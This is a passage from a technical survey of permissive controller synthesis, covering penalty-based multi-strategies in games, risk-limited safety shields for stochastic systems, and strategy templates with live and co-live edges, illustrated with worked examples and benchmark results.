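- If p is even, compute the lowest penalties in the game without its parity objective. Then solve the part of the original game from which the controller cannot force a visit to p. The largest penalty found in either computation is correct for the vertices where it occurs, and for every vertex from which the environment can force the token to one of them.
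- If p is odd, solve the part of the game from which the environment cannot force a visit to p. The smallest penalty found there is correct for the vertices where it occurs, and for every vertex from which the controller can force the token to one of them. If that part is empty, the controller loses everywhere.

In either case, the algorithm removes the vertices it has settled and continues with the rest. For a game with n vertices, m edges, d priorities and largest weight W, it takes time of order n^(d+3)·m·W. Running a general algorithm on the polynomial translation could take time of order n^(3d+10)·W. In a Büchi game (d = 2) with 100 vertices, the powers of n alone are 10¹⁰ and 10³². The faster algorithm avoids building either translation by sorting the successors of each vertex, as the reachability algorithm does. It runs in polynomial time if the number of priorities is fixed and every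 edge has weight 1, so that the penalty is the average number of blocked edges per step.

### Trading freedom against speed

Later researchers extended penalties to timed and stochastic games, and combined them with other quantities. Brihaye and Goeminne (2023), in *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness*, consider a controller meant to reach a target quickly and leave many moves open. Each edge has two weights, a cost for using it and a penalty for blocking it.

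In their example, the controller must block a losing branch at the start, for a penalty of 2. Shortly before the target, the environment may send the token to a vertex from which the controller can go directly to the target or take a higher-cost detour. Blocking the detour raises the penalty to 12 but keeps the worst-case cost at 6. Allowing it keeps the penalty at 2 but raises the worst-case cost to 16, so neither strategy is better on both counts.

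Brihaye and Goeminne show that if the designer ranks the two quantities, for example by taking the lowest possible cost and then the lowest penalty compatible with it, deciding whether the controller can guarantee a given pair of values is in NP. If the designer instead sets a separate limit for each quantity, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. The controller may then have to remember how much of each limit it has used, and its task can be as hard as that of a player who takes turns with an opponent to choose numbers that must add up to an exact total. An exponential-time algorithm can list all the best compromises for the designer to choose from.

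A second limit of this kind could fix one weakness of using penalties alone. In a reachability version of the wait-or-go game, blocking the wait at once and blocking it after a thousand moves both have penalty 1. If waiting costs 1 per move, the two strategies have different worst-case costs, although the stricter one has the lower cost.

### Several players with their own targets

Goeminne and Monmege (2025), in *Permissive Equilibria in Multiplayer Reachability Games*, extend penalties to games in which each player has their own target and need not oppose the others. A player may have no winning strategy in such a game, so the usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. They give each player a multi-strategy and call the result a permissive Nash equilibrium if the players are in a Nash equilibrium however they choose among their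 allowed moves.

Comparing multi-strategies by inclusion gives no best one here either, even with a single player, for the same reason as in the wait-or-go game. Goeminne and Monmege therefore count penalties separately for each player. A player's main penalty covers plays in which everyone follows the agreed multi-strategies, and the retaliation penalty covers play after someone deviates.

The plays of a permissive Nash equilibrium form a tree, and two conditions characterise the trees that can occur:

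- Wherever a player has at least two allowed moves, either all continuations reach that player's target or none does. Otherwise the player could choose a losing move and then gain by switching to a winning one.
- If a player could force a win by making a blocked move, every allowed continuation from that point must already be a win for that player.

In a game with a single opponent, a multi-strategy must guarantee the controller's objective. A permissive equilibrium, however, can let a player choose among moves that all lose, as long as the player cannot win by playing differently.

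One example has two players and a starting vertex at which player 1 has three moves. Two of them lead to player 1's target, and the equilibrium blocks the third, which would make player 1 lose. It also blocks a harmless edge further on, so player 1's main penalty is 2. Unblocking the harmless edge preserves the equilibrium and lowers the penalty to 1.

This equilibrium depends on a threat, however. If player 1 made the blocked move, player 2 would have to pass up a chance to win to make player 1 lose. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring an equilibrium after every history, including those that occur only if a player deviates. In the permissive subgame perfect equilibrium that Goeminne and Monmege give for the same game, player 2 takes the winning move at that point and blocks two others, with weights 1 and 10, which raises player 2's main penalty from 0 to 11.

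For both kinds of equilibrium, an algorithm can decide whether one exists within given limits on the penalties, using memory polynomial in the size of the game and in the largest limit. The designer can also require that certain players reach their targets in every allowed play, or in at least one.

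## Permissive control when the environment is random

If a robot's motor sometimes fails, no controller can guarantee that the robot reaches its charger, but one may be able to guarantee that it does so with probability 0.99. Such requirements link choices that never occur in the same play. If a coin toss sends the robot left or right, the risks it takes on either side count towards the same limit on the probability of failure, so whether an action on the left is acceptable can depend on what the robot would have done on the right.

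### Multi-strategies in stochastic games

Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, extended penalties from two-player games to stochastic games. A stochastic game is an MDP in which some states belong to the controller and others to the environment. The owner of the current state picks an action, and chance then picks the next state. The requirement bounds either the probability of reaching a target or an expected total reward, which can also represent a quantity to keep low, such as time. A multi-strategy is sound if every strategy that follows it meets the requirement, whatever the environment does. The paper considers only memoryless multi-strategies.

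In its main example, a robot moves between four locations, and a second robot may get in its way when it goes east. The first robot has to reach its destination in at most 5 moves on average. Going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east and then south takes 5, so a sound multi-strategy can allow both routes. The best one blocks only the move back north after going south.

Dräger and colleagues add up the weights of blocked actions in two ways:

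- The static penalty is the sum over all of the controller's states, however unlikely the play is to reach them.
- The dynamic penalty is the expected sum along the play, in the worst case over the environment's choices and the controller's allowed ones.

The dynamic penalty can be tiny even if a multi-strategy blocks important actions. It is 0.001 in a case study on deploying services in a computing cloud, because the multi-strategy blocks actions only in situations that rarely arise.

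### Drawing the allowed set at random

A randomised multi-strategy draws the set of allowed actions at random at each visit. Suppose it allows both east and south with probability 0.5, only south with probability 0.3, and only east with probability 0.2. The robot can then go south with any overall probability from 0.3 to 0.8, depending on how it chooses when both are allowed.

Randomising can lower the penalty. Suppose the controller chooses once between action a, with reward 1, and action b, with reward 0, and the expected reward must be at least 0.5. Blocking b has weight 1 and blocking a has weight 0. A deterministic multi-strategy has to block b, because a controller allowed to take b could always do so and get reward 0, so the penalty is 1. A randomised multi-strategy can allow only a with probability 1/2 and only b with probability 1/2, which makes the expected reward and the penalty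 both 0.5.

But with static penalties, an optimal randomised multi-strategy may not exist. In an example from Dräger and colleagues, the controller can wait or go to a target for a reward of 1, and the expected reward must be at least 1. Blocking the wait has weight 1. A multi-strategy that blocks it with probability ε > 0 at each visit is sound, because the controller then leaves with probability 1, and its static penalty is ε. A smaller ε always gives a lower penalty, but ε = 0 is unsound because it lets the controller wait for ever. As in the wait-or-go game, the designer can always allow a little more delay.

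The dynamic penalty does not favour delay in this example. A controller that waits whenever it can makes 1/ε visits on average before it has to leave. Each visit adds ε to the penalty, so the expected total is 1 for every ε. Dräger and colleagues left open whether an optimal multi-strategy always exists for dynamic penalties. There are only finitely many deterministic memoryless multi-strategies, so if any of them is sound, one is optimal within that class.

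### Why chance makes the problem harder

In two-player reachability games, Bouyer and colleagues' algorithm finds the lowest penalty in polynomial time. In stochastic games, deciding whether a sound multi-strategy meets a given penalty limit is NP-hard, whether penalties are static or dynamic and whether or not randomisation is allowed. Dräger and colleagues prove this by reducing the knapsack problem to it. In the knapsack problem, one must choose items with a high enough total value and a low enough total weight.

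The construction for deterministic multi-strategies and static penalties starts with a random move to one of n states, each with probability 1/n. At state i the controller can try for the target, which succeeds with probability vᵢ, or stay where it is. Blocking the option to stay adds wᵢ to the penalty. State i adds vᵢ/n to the guaranteed probability of success if the multi-strategy blocks that option, and nothing otherwise, because the controller may then stay for ever. To guarantee a probability of V/n with a penalty of at most W, the designer must therefore find a set of states whose values vᵢ add up to at least V and whose weights wᵢ add up to at most W.

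Because the state is chosen at random, all the states contribute to one total, and the designer has to weigh them against each other. If an opponent chose the state, only the state with the lowest guaranteed probability would count, and the designer could deal with each state separately.

For deterministic multi-strategies the problem is in NP. For randomised ones, Dräger and colleagues show only that it is in PSPACE. The best probabilities in the randomised case may be irrational. For example, if two blocking probabilities must have a product of at least x, their sum is smallest when both equal √x. The randomised problem is therefore at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a given number, and the exact difficulty of that comparison is a long-standing question in computational geometry.

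### Solving it as an integer program

Dräger and colleagues translate the search for a deterministic multi-strategy into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variable y(s,a) is 1 if the multi-strategy allows action a in state s and 0 if it blocks it. The variable x(s) stands for the expected reward that the multi-strategy guarantees from s. For static penalties, the program minimises the sum of weight(s,a)·(1 − y(s,a)) under these constraints:

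- In each of the controller's states, at least one y(s,a) is 1.
- At the initial state, x is at least the required reward.
- For each action of the controller, x(s) ≤ reward(s,a) + the average of x over the next states + (1 − y(s,a)).
- For each action of the environment, the same inequality holds without the last term.

The program first rescales the rewards so that every x(s) is below 1. The term 1 − y(s,a) then makes the constraint hold automatically for a blocked action.

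In the waiting example, these constraints alone would let the solver count a reward that the controller never collects. Waiting earns nothing and leads back to s, so its constraint is x(s) ≤ x(s), which every value satisfies. Additional variables prevent this mistake by giving each state a rank. If x(s) is positive, every allowed action must either earn a reward or have a possible next state of lower rank. Waiting does neither, so the solver has to block it. The ranks serve the same purpose as a progress measure in a parity game.

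For randomised multi-strategies, the method restricts the probabilities to multiples of 1/M. It needs at most two allowed sets per state, and the designer can get the penalty as close to the optimum as they want by making M large enough.

The table compares the time needed to find a single strategy with the time needed to find an optimal deterministic multi-strategy, using Gurobi, the faster of the two main solvers overall.

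| Case study | Requirement | States | Single strategy | Multi-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud deployment | success with probability at least 0.999 | 34,953 | 0.10 s | 4.73 s |
| Household energy use | user breaks the protocol with probability at most 0.1 | 62,245 | 5.64 s | 19.40 s |
| Futures investor | expected profit of at least 8.99 | 21,593 | 2.20 s | 208.95 s |
| Team formation | task done with probability at least 0.9999 | 96,666 | 0.83 s | 3.84 s |

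The investor example took longest to solve despite having the fewest states. Solving time also depends on the number of actions in the controller's states, because each action adds an integer variable. In the solution, an investor who buys shares immediately can then act freely and still expect 90% of the maximum profit. In the energy example, lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the penalty from 52 to 186.

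Randomising reduced the penalty from 1.01 to 0.903 in a small model of a phone application. In a sensor network, it reduced the penalty from 2 to 0.38 with M = 100. With M = 200 the penalty fell only to 1.9, because the solver reached its five-minute time limit on the larger program before finding an optimum.

All these results assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) needs only an interval for each probability. Its multi-strategies meet the requirement for all values in the intervals, and the method handles models with hundreds of thousands of states.

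### No safe shield allows every safe policy

We can use a penalty to rank any two multi-strategies, even if neither subsumes the other. Heck and colleagues instead compare shields by inclusion, and find that there may be no greatest shield when risk is limited.

In this framework, the agent proposes a choice, which is a probability distribution over actions, after each history. The history records earlier choices as well as states and actions. The shield either returns the choice unchanged or replaces it. A shield allows a policy if it leaves every choice of that policy unchanged. A shield is safe if, whatever the agent's policy, the probability of disaster under the shield stays within the limit. It is maximally permissive if it allows every policy that is already safe.

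A shield decides whether to permit a choice using only the history and that choice, so it cannot allow an arbitrary set of policies. If every history of a policy π is also a history of some policy that the shield allows, the shield must permit π's choice at every step, and therefore allows π too. Heck and colleagues call this history mixing.

This is enough to prove their impossibility theorem. In the coin-toss example, the agent goes to a left or a right state, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the probability of disaster may be at most 0.5. Consider three policies:

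- Policy A takes the fatal action only on the left.
- Policy B takes it only on the right.
- Policy C takes it on both sides.

Policies A and B each lead to disaster with probability 0.5, so a maximally permissive shield allows both. Every history of C is a history of A if it goes left and of B if it goes right. By history mixing, the shield also allows C, which leads to disaster with certainty. So no shield for this example is both safe and maximally permissive.

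The same is true for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, after adding a suitable chance step at the start. For a limit of 0.1, this step could lead to disaster with probability 0.05, to the coin toss with probability 0.1, and to a harmless end otherwise. The total risk is then at most 0.1 exactly when the risk from the coin toss onward is at most 0.5.

The shield lacks information about what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. More memory would not help, because no history contains that information.

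### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

The optimistic shield makes up for the missing information by assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible on the other branches. For each choice in the history, it multiplies the increase that choice causes in the lowest achievable risk by the probability of reaching it. It accepts choices as long as the sum of these products is at most the limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. In the coin-toss example, the fatal action on the left adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the most the shield accepts. The same is true on the right, so the shield allows policy C. Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield allows every safe policy, but it also allows some unsafe ones.

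The pessimistic shield works as if the agent acted as dangerously as possible on the other branches. It permits a risky choice only after the agent's earlier choices have lowered the highest possible risk far enough. In the example, the highest possible risk is 1, so the agent would have to lower it by 0.5. The fatal action does not lower it at all, so the shield blocks that action on both sides. The shield is always safe, but here it allows only the harmless actions.

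A **saturated** shield is a safe shield that cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. For any p between 0 and 1, one saturated shield for the example lets the agent take the fatal action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. The total risk is at most 0.5·p + 0.5·(1 − p) = 0.5. There are infinitely many such shields, and none of them allows everything that another allows. In general, every saturated shield allows whatever the pessimistic shield allows, and the optimistic shield is the least permissive shield that allows everything any saturated shield allows.

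A similar structure appears when the requirement is a reward. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014) studies sets of actions whose worst-case reward is close to the optimum. One MDP can have several such sets to which no further action can be added. They all contain the same more conservative policy, much as all saturated shields include the pessimistic one.

### Building a permissive shield from experience

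Heck and colleagues give no algorithm that computes a complete saturated shield in general, but they give one that approaches it. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of histories and the choices an agent made after them. It adds each choice to the shield if the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would allow still respects the limit. The resulting shield depends on the order in which choices are added. In the coin-toss example, adding the fatal action on the left rules out adding it on the right later.

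The shield can also grow while the agent is running, but only between episodes. Suppose it could accept a new choice immediately. Whichever way the coin sent the agent, the shield would accept the fatal action there, since it had not yet accepted the one on the other side. Policy C would again lead to certain disaster, even though every version of the shield was safe. Updating between episodes avoids this because the shield is fixed before the coin toss.

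The experiments used a small corridor, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks. The following results are for the smaller drone task, with a limit of 0.2 and an agent trained without regard to safety. Without a shield, this agent crashes with probability 0.24.

| Shield | Probability of disaster | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, allows only the safest actions | 0 | 21% |
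| Pessimistic | 0 | 21% |
| Built from a log, without memory | 0.05 | 24% |
| Built between episodes | 0.16 | 54% |
| Built from a log, with memory | 0.20 | 66% |
| Optimistic | 0.24 | 100% |
| Blocks single actions that raise the risk too much | 0.24 | 100% |

The two shields with memory, one built from a log and the other between episodes, allowed much more than the classical shield and stayed within the limit. In the corridor, with a limit of 0.1, they allowed 20% of choices, while the classical shield allowed 2% and the shield without memory allowed no more than that. In the larger drone task, however, the rule about single actions allowed 92% with a risk of 0.14, while the shield with memory built from a log allowed only 74%. The rule about single actions gives no guarantee in general, because many small increases in risk can add up.

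The benefit also depends on the agent. When an agent chose actions at random in the smaller drone task, the shields with memory allowed 72% of choices, the same share as the classical shield, probably because such an agent seldom repeats a long history. In most experiments, the shield with memory that was built from a log came close to its final share of allowed choices within 40,000 logged steps, but it needed more steps for the agent in the table. The shields answered at least 700 queries a second and used less than 500 megabytes of memory.

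The poor result without memory in the table is consistent with theory. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) proves that, under the same safety limit, policies that take time into account can reach a target with a higher probability than any policy that ignores it, and the difference can be arbitrarily close to 1. The memoryless multi-strategies of Dräger and colleagues may therefore do much worse than strategies with memory.

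### Dividing the risk in advance

Another way to limit the total risk is to limit the risk at each step. *RECREG* (2026) sets limits ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, … whose sum is at most the overall limit ε. At step t, the shield accepts the agent's action only if a backup policy could take over afterwards and keep the risk below εₜ. The overall risk is then at most ε. This method is simple but can be strict. In the coin-toss example, the fatal action carries a risk of 1 once the coin has landed, so the shield blocks it whichever side the coin lands on.

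*ProSh* (2025) instead pairs each state with a risk budget and lets the agent divide the budget among the possible next states, so that the average stays approximately the same. An agent with a budget of 0.5 before the coin toss can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse. The agent therefore commits to a budget for each branch before the toss, which provides the information an ordinary shield lacks. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds safety information to the states, and shows that this can guarantee safety throughout learning without excluding the best safe policy. A drawback of budgets is that the agent has to choose them as well as its actions, so an engineer cannot simply put the shield around an existing agent.

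### Conflicts between branches and conflicts in the limit

The coin-toss example and the wait-or-go game both lack a greatest solution, but for different reasons. In the coin-toss example, two permissions are harmless separately but dangerous together, because they apply on different branches and their risks add up. In the wait-or-go game, any finite number of permissions to wait is harmless, but infinitely many allow the controller to lose.

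| | Büchi and parity objectives | A limit on the risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Combining two correct solutions | always correct | may be incorrect |
| Combining an endless sequence of ever more permissive correct solutions | may be incorrect | always correct |
| Maximal solutions | none, unless there is a greatest one | always exist, often many |

The second row explains why saturated shields always exist. Take a sequence of ever more permissive safe shields, and suppose that their combination allowed an unsafe policy. The risk of that policy is strictly above the limit, so for some N, the risk of disaster within the first N steps is already above the limit. Those steps involve only finitely many histories and choices. Each is allowed by some shield in the sequence, so the most permissive of these shields allows them all. That shield would then be unsafe, which is a contradiction. Heck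 and colleagues use this argument with Zorn's lemma, a standard principle of set theory, to prove that a maximal safe shield exists.

The argument fails for the strategies Sₖ in the wait-or-go game because a controller that waits forever commits no violation within any finite number of steps.

A single requirement can involve both conflicts. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to one of two bays, where it can either wait or leave to deliver a parcel. It must deliver the parcel with probability at least 0.5. If the robot does not randomise, a shield has to make it leave at least one of the bays eventually, and the designer can choose which. However many waits the shield allows there, it could allow one more, so this problem has no maximal shield either.

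## Strategy templates: progress as a condition on edges

A multi-strategy specifies the allowed moves at each step separately, so it cannot express "eventually". Methods based on deadlines or penalties keep this format and its limits. Another approach is to place conditions on the whole play and let the controller use any strategy whose plays all meet them.

Without further requirements, the objective itself would serve as the description, because it is a condition on the whole play and a strategy wins exactly when all its plays meet it. In the wait-or-go game, "visit g infinitely often" covers every Sₖ as well as the strategy that waits at most n times before the nth delivery. But this only repeats the specification and does not identify where the controller can win from or which moves bring progress. A more useful description is one that a controller can apply locally, at its current vertex,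 and that an engineer can compute efficiently and combine with the description for another objective.

In their 2023 paper on parity games, Anand and colleagues use only conditions on the controller's edges and call a set of these conditions a strategy template. They write the conditions in linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe single plays. The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", so □◇ means "infinitely often" and ◇□ means "always from some point on".

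| Condition | What it requires | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe edge e | never take e | □¬e |
| Co-live edge e | take e only finitely often | ◇□¬e |
| Live group H (a set of edges) | if the play visits a source of H infinitely often, take edges of H infinitely often | □◇source(H) → □◇H |

A source of H is a vertex where some edge of H starts. The edges of a live group can start at different vertices, and it is enough for the play to take one of these edges infinitely often.

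A strategy follows a template if all its plays meet the template's conditions. The template is winning if every strategy that follows it wins from the whole winning region, and maximally permissive if every winning strategy follows it. Unsafe edges are the only moves a template forbids outright. The controller may take a co-live edge or ignore a live group at any given step, as long as it does not do so forever. The plays that meet a template therefore need not form a closed set, so the impossibility theorem for multi-strategies does not apply.

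### Three objectives on one graph

The main example of Anand and colleagues has six vertices. The controller owns a and d. It can move the token from a to a, b, c or d, and from d to a, b or e. The environment owns b and can move the token from there to a or d. A token that reaches e always returns to b, and the environment can route it through f on the way.

| Objective | Template |
|---|---|
| Never visit f | unsafe edge d→e |
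| Visit c or d infinitely often | live group {a→c, a→d} |
| Visit b only finitely often | co-live edges a→b, d→b and d→e |

For the objective of visiting c or d, the controller could fail by staying at a for ever or by repeatedly going to b, from where the environment can keep sending the token back to a. Taking a→c or a→d infinitely often avoids both failures and still lets the controller loop at a or visit b any finite number of times in between.

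Live groups cannot replace the co-live edges for the objective about b. For example, the groups {a→a, a→c, a→d} and {d→a} contain all the edges that avoid b, but a controller that alternates between visiting c and visiting b satisfies both and visits b infinitely often.

To meet all three objectives, the controller follows all three templates at once. It never takes d→e, eventually stops taking a→b and d→b, and keeps taking a→c or a→d.

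### Büchi and co-Büchi templates

For a safety objective, the template lists the controller's edges that leave the winning region, as in the greatest winning strategy. For a Büchi objective, the algorithm works outwards from the target:

1. Compute the winning region, mark the controller's edges out of it as unsafe, and discard all other vertices. Let X be the set of target vertices that remain.
2. Let A consist of X and all vertices from which the token must reach X, whatever either player does.
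3. Find the controller's vertices outside A that have an edge into A. All their edges into A form one live group. Add these vertices to A and call the result X.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until A is the whole winning region.

In the example with target {c, d}, step 2 adds nothing at first, because b can lead back to a. Step 3 finds a and produces the live group {a→c, a→d}. In the next round, b joins the set because both its successors are now in it, and e and f follow.

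To see why the template wins, number the vertices by the order in which the algorithm added them, starting with 0 for the target. Take a play that follows the template, and let k be the smallest number that appears infinitely often. Suppose k is not 0. From some vertices numbered k, the token has to reach a smaller number, and at the others a live group requires the controller to move to a smaller number infinitely often. Either way, a smaller number would appear infinitely often, which contradicts the choice of k.

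A co-Büchi objective needs co-live edges instead:

1. Compute the winning region and the unsafe edges as before.
2. Find the set A of vertices from which the controller can stay inside the good vertices for ever. Mark the controller's edges out of A as co-live.
3. Find the vertices outside A from which the controller can force the token into A in one move. Mark as co-live all the controller's edges from these vertices that do not lead into A, then add the vertices to A. Repeat this step until it adds nothing.
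4. Remove A from the graph and return to step 2, until no vertices are left.

When b is the only bad vertex in the example, A starts as {a, c, d}, and the edges out of A are the three co-live edges in the table. The return to step 2 matters when the environment can put off a bad visit. Suppose the environment can stay at a harmless vertex p or move to a bad vertex q. From q, the token must go to a harmless vertex r and remain there. The play visits q at most once, so the controller wins. The first round removes r and q but not p, because the controller cannot force the environment to leave p. Once q is gone, staying at p is safe, so the second round removes p.

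With n vertices and m edges, the Büchi and co-Büchi algorithms each take time of order n·m.

### Parity templates

For parity objectives, Anand and colleagues extend Wiesław Zielonka's algorithm, which solves a game by recursively solving smaller ones. *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) restates it for the convention that the smallest recurring priority determines the winner. Let p be the smallest priority in the game.

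If p is even, the controller would like to see it infinitely often:

- Let A be the controller's attractor of the vertices with priority p, and solve the game without A.
- If the controller wins everywhere in that smaller game, it wins everywhere in the full one. Keep the template for the smaller game and add live groups that lead through A to priority p.
- Otherwise, remove the region where the environment wins, together with the environment's attractor of it, and solve what remains.

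If p is odd, the controller must eventually avoid it:

- Let A be the environment's attractor of the vertices with priority p, and solve the game without A.
- If the controller wins nowhere in that smaller game, it wins nowhere in the full one.
- Otherwise, let U be the region where it wins. Mark the controller's edges out of U as co-live and add live groups that lead to U. Then remove U and the controller's attractor of it, solve what remains, and put the templates together.

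At the end, the controller's edges from its winning region into the losing region become unsafe.

An example in the 2023 paper has eight vertices, a to h, and the controller wins from all of them. With the priorities translated, the algorithm recurses through the following games and collects the conditions as each call returns.

| Smallest priority left | Vertices set aside | Condition |
|---|---|---|
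| 0, at d | d and h | live group {h→d} |
| 1, at c | c | co-live edge b→c |
| 2, at b | a and b | live group {a→b} |
| 4, at f | e, f and g | live groups {g→f} and {f→f} |

The co-live edge ensures that the token returns to c only finitely often. The live group {h→d} applies only if the token visits h infinitely often. In that case the token must also visit d infinitely often, and d's priority, 0, outweighs every other priority.

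The algorithm takes time of order n^(d+O(1)), where d is the largest priority, the same bound as Zielonka's original algorithm. An engineer can therefore compute a template for infinitely many winning strategies, instead of just one strategy, within the same worst-case bound.

### What a live group leaves out

In the wait-or-go game, the Büchi algorithm produces the live group {w→g}, and every winning strategy follows it. Other games are less fortunate. Anand and colleagues restrict their example to the vertices a, b and d and ask the controller to visit d infinitely often. The algorithm returns the live group {a→d}. Now consider this strategy:

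- From d, go to a.
- From a, go to b if the token last came from d.
- From a, go to d if the environment has just sent the token back from b.

The strategy wins because the environment can avoid moving the token from b to d only once before the controller moves it there itself. But if the environment always moves from b to d, the play repeats a, b, d forever. This play visits a infinitely often and never takes a→d, so it violates the live group. The template is therefore not maximally permissive.

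The live group requires the controller to make progress by its own moves, even if the environment's moves already make progress. In this game, weakening the condition to apply only when the play stops visiting d would make it equivalent to the objective, that the play must not stop visiting d. A play that stops visiting d must keep visiting a but cannot keep taking a→d, so it would always violate the weaker condition.

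For an engineer this loss is mild, because the controller may still rely on the environment any finite number of times between two uses of a→d. A counter with a fixed limit would restrict the controller much more.

### Descriptions that leave nothing out

Other work keeps every winning strategy without merely restating the objective. *A Compositional Framework for Controller Synthesis* (Baier, Klein and Klüppelholz, 2011) treats a strategy as a generator of decision functions, each of which fixes the controller's choices from what it has observed. A most general strategy generates all the decision functions that guarantee the objective. The paper shows that a finite-state controller can realise such a strategy for safety objectives and for objectives that a play fulfils after finitely many steps. Klein's thesis, *Compositional Synthesis and Most General Controllers* (2013), extends the result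 to every enforceable objective that a finite automaton on infinite sequences can express, even if the controller observes the system only partly.

As Phalakarn and colleagues summarise it, *Compositional Construction of Most General Controllers* (Klein, Baier and Klüppelholz, 2015) uses a template that lists the legal choices after each observable history, and a fairness condition that governs how the controller chooses among them. The fairness condition imposes a requirement that no list of legal choices can express.

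Strategy templates are meant to handle objectives that arrive one after another. An engineer builds a controller for the first objective, treats the system and this controller together as a new system, and builds a controller for the second objective on top of it. Each controller therefore has to leave the next one as many choices as possible.

Anand and colleagues accept that these templates are maximally permissive but say they are more complicated and take more computation than their own. They also say that combining several objectives restricts the templates so much that solutions are lost. This claim is surprising because the method starts from all winning strategies, and nobody has tested it experimentally. Klein's thesis reports an implementation in the verification toolset Vereofy, but Anand and colleagues found none available for comparison. Baier and Klüppelholz have since co-authored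 a paper with them on templates for games with simultaneous moves.

Zhu and De Giacomo's description for tasks that end is also complete. It pairs two multi-strategies with a requirement to switch from one to the other. Building the description takes little extra computation because both multi-strategies come from computing the winning region. Zhu and De Giacomo want the agent to be free to choose among strategies so that it can take up additional tasks on the way. One switch is enough because the target needs only one visit. For a Büchi objective, the requirement would have to start again after every visit, and a live group expresses this kind of recurring requirement.

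### From a template to a strategy

A template does not tell the controller what to do next, so someone still has to choose a strategy that follows it. This is easy if the template is conflict-free, which means that

- every vertex has an outgoing edge that is neither unsafe nor co-live,
- every source of a live group has an edge in that group that is neither unsafe nor co-live.

The algorithms above always return conflict-free templates. To extract a strategy from such a template, Anand and colleagues delete all unsafe and co-live edges and let the controller take the remaining edges of each vertex in turn. This extraction takes time proportional to the number of edges. In the wait-or-go game, the robot then alternates between waiting and going.

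The extracted strategy loses much of the template's freedom because it never takes a co-live edge, even though the template allows any finite number of uses. Phalakarn and colleagues propose a randomised strategy to recover some of that freedom. Each edge that is not unsafe starts with weight 1, and the controller picks edges with probability proportional to their weights. Each use of an edge multiplies its weight by α < 1 if the edge is co-live, and by β ≥ 1 if it is in a live group. They conclude that the controller uses a co-live edge infinitely often with probability 0.

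The game with vertices x and y shows that this conclusion is wrong. The controller must eventually stay at x, the edge x→y is co-live, and there are no live groups. With α = 1/2, a controller that has left x k times leaves it again with probability 1/(2ᵏ + 1) at each step it spends there. This probability stays the same until the controller next leaves, so the controller leaves again with probability 1. This is true for every k, so the controller almost surely leaves x infinitely often and loses.

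The rule works if it reduces the weight at every visit to x, whether or not the controller leaves. The probabilities of leaving are then 1/2, 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on. Their sum, about 1.26, is the average number of departures. Because this average is finite, the controller almost surely leaves only finitely many times.

Phalakarn and colleagues also point out that two templates can allow the same plays and still lead to different strategies. If a token must eventually leave the vertices u and v, it is enough to mark either u→v or v→u as co-live, because a play cannot use one of them infinitely often without the other. Marking both allows the same plays, but an extraction that deletes co-live edges then deletes two instead of one. Phalakarn and colleagues leave open how to find the smallest template equivalent to a given one.

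### Combining objectives

Combining two templates means taking all the conditions of both. This handles the example where the permissive strategy of Bernet and colleagues fails, in which the controller moves from s to l or r and back. The objective of visiting l infinitely often gives the live group {s→l}. If an engineer later requires infinitely many visits to r as well, that adds {s→r}. The two groups do not conflict, and the extracted strategy alternates between l and r.

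Two templates can conflict even if each is conflict-free on its own. If one template marks a→c and a→d as unsafe and another marks a→a and a→b as co-live, the controller has no edge left that it can take from a infinitely often. It can follow both templates only if the play eventually stops visiting a. Anand and colleagues therefore find all vertices with a conflict, add the requirement that the play visits them only finitely often, and compute the templates again. For a parity objective, they only need to give those vertices an odd priority that outweighs all others. The process ends after at most n² rounds.

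The result is always correct, but it can miss solutions. In the six-vertex example, let b have priority 0, a priority 2 and the other vertices priority 1. The controller wins this parity game if it visits b infinitely often or eventually loops at a for ever. It can force a visit to b from every vertex, so the algorithm returns a template for only the first way of winning, the live group {a→b, d→b, d→e}. Now add the objective of visiting b only finitely often, which makes the same three edges co-live. This creates conflicts at a and d, so the algorithm requires the controller to avoid both vertices in the long run. That is impossible, and the algorithm reports that the controller wins nowhere. In fact, the controller wins from every vertex by going to a and staying there.

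The parity template restricts the controller to one way of winning and excludes another. This loss is unrelated to help from the environment. It is a mild limitation for a single objective but can become serious when a second objective requires the excluded option.

### How often conflicts matter

Anand and colleagues tested how often this happens with a tool called PeSTel. They compared it with GenZiel, an algorithm by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman that solves games with several parity objectives and never misses a solution. They used games from the Reactive Synthesis Competition. In 200 of them, they turned one complex objective into several simple parity objectives. To more than 1,400 others, they added randomly generated parity objectives. A tool timed out if it needed more than 10 seconds for a game.

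| Games | Objectives arrive | PeSTel, mean time | GenZiel, mean time | PeSTel faster in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted | all at once | 343 ms | 64 ms | 74% of games |
| With random objectives | all at once | 60 ms | 47 ms | 93% of games |
| With random objectives | one by one | 91 ms | 208 ms | 97% of games |

When all the objectives are known from the start, PeSTel is faster than GenZiel in most games but slower on average, because it takes very long on a few games in which the controller wins nowhere once all objectives apply. GenZiel detects this quickly, whereas PeSTel first computes a separate template for almost every objective. If the objectives arrive one by one, PeSTel reuses its earlier templates, but GenZiel has to start again each time. The worst-case bounds also favor templates, because their exponent depends only on the objective with the most priorities, while GenZiel's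 adds up the numbers of priorities of all the objectives.

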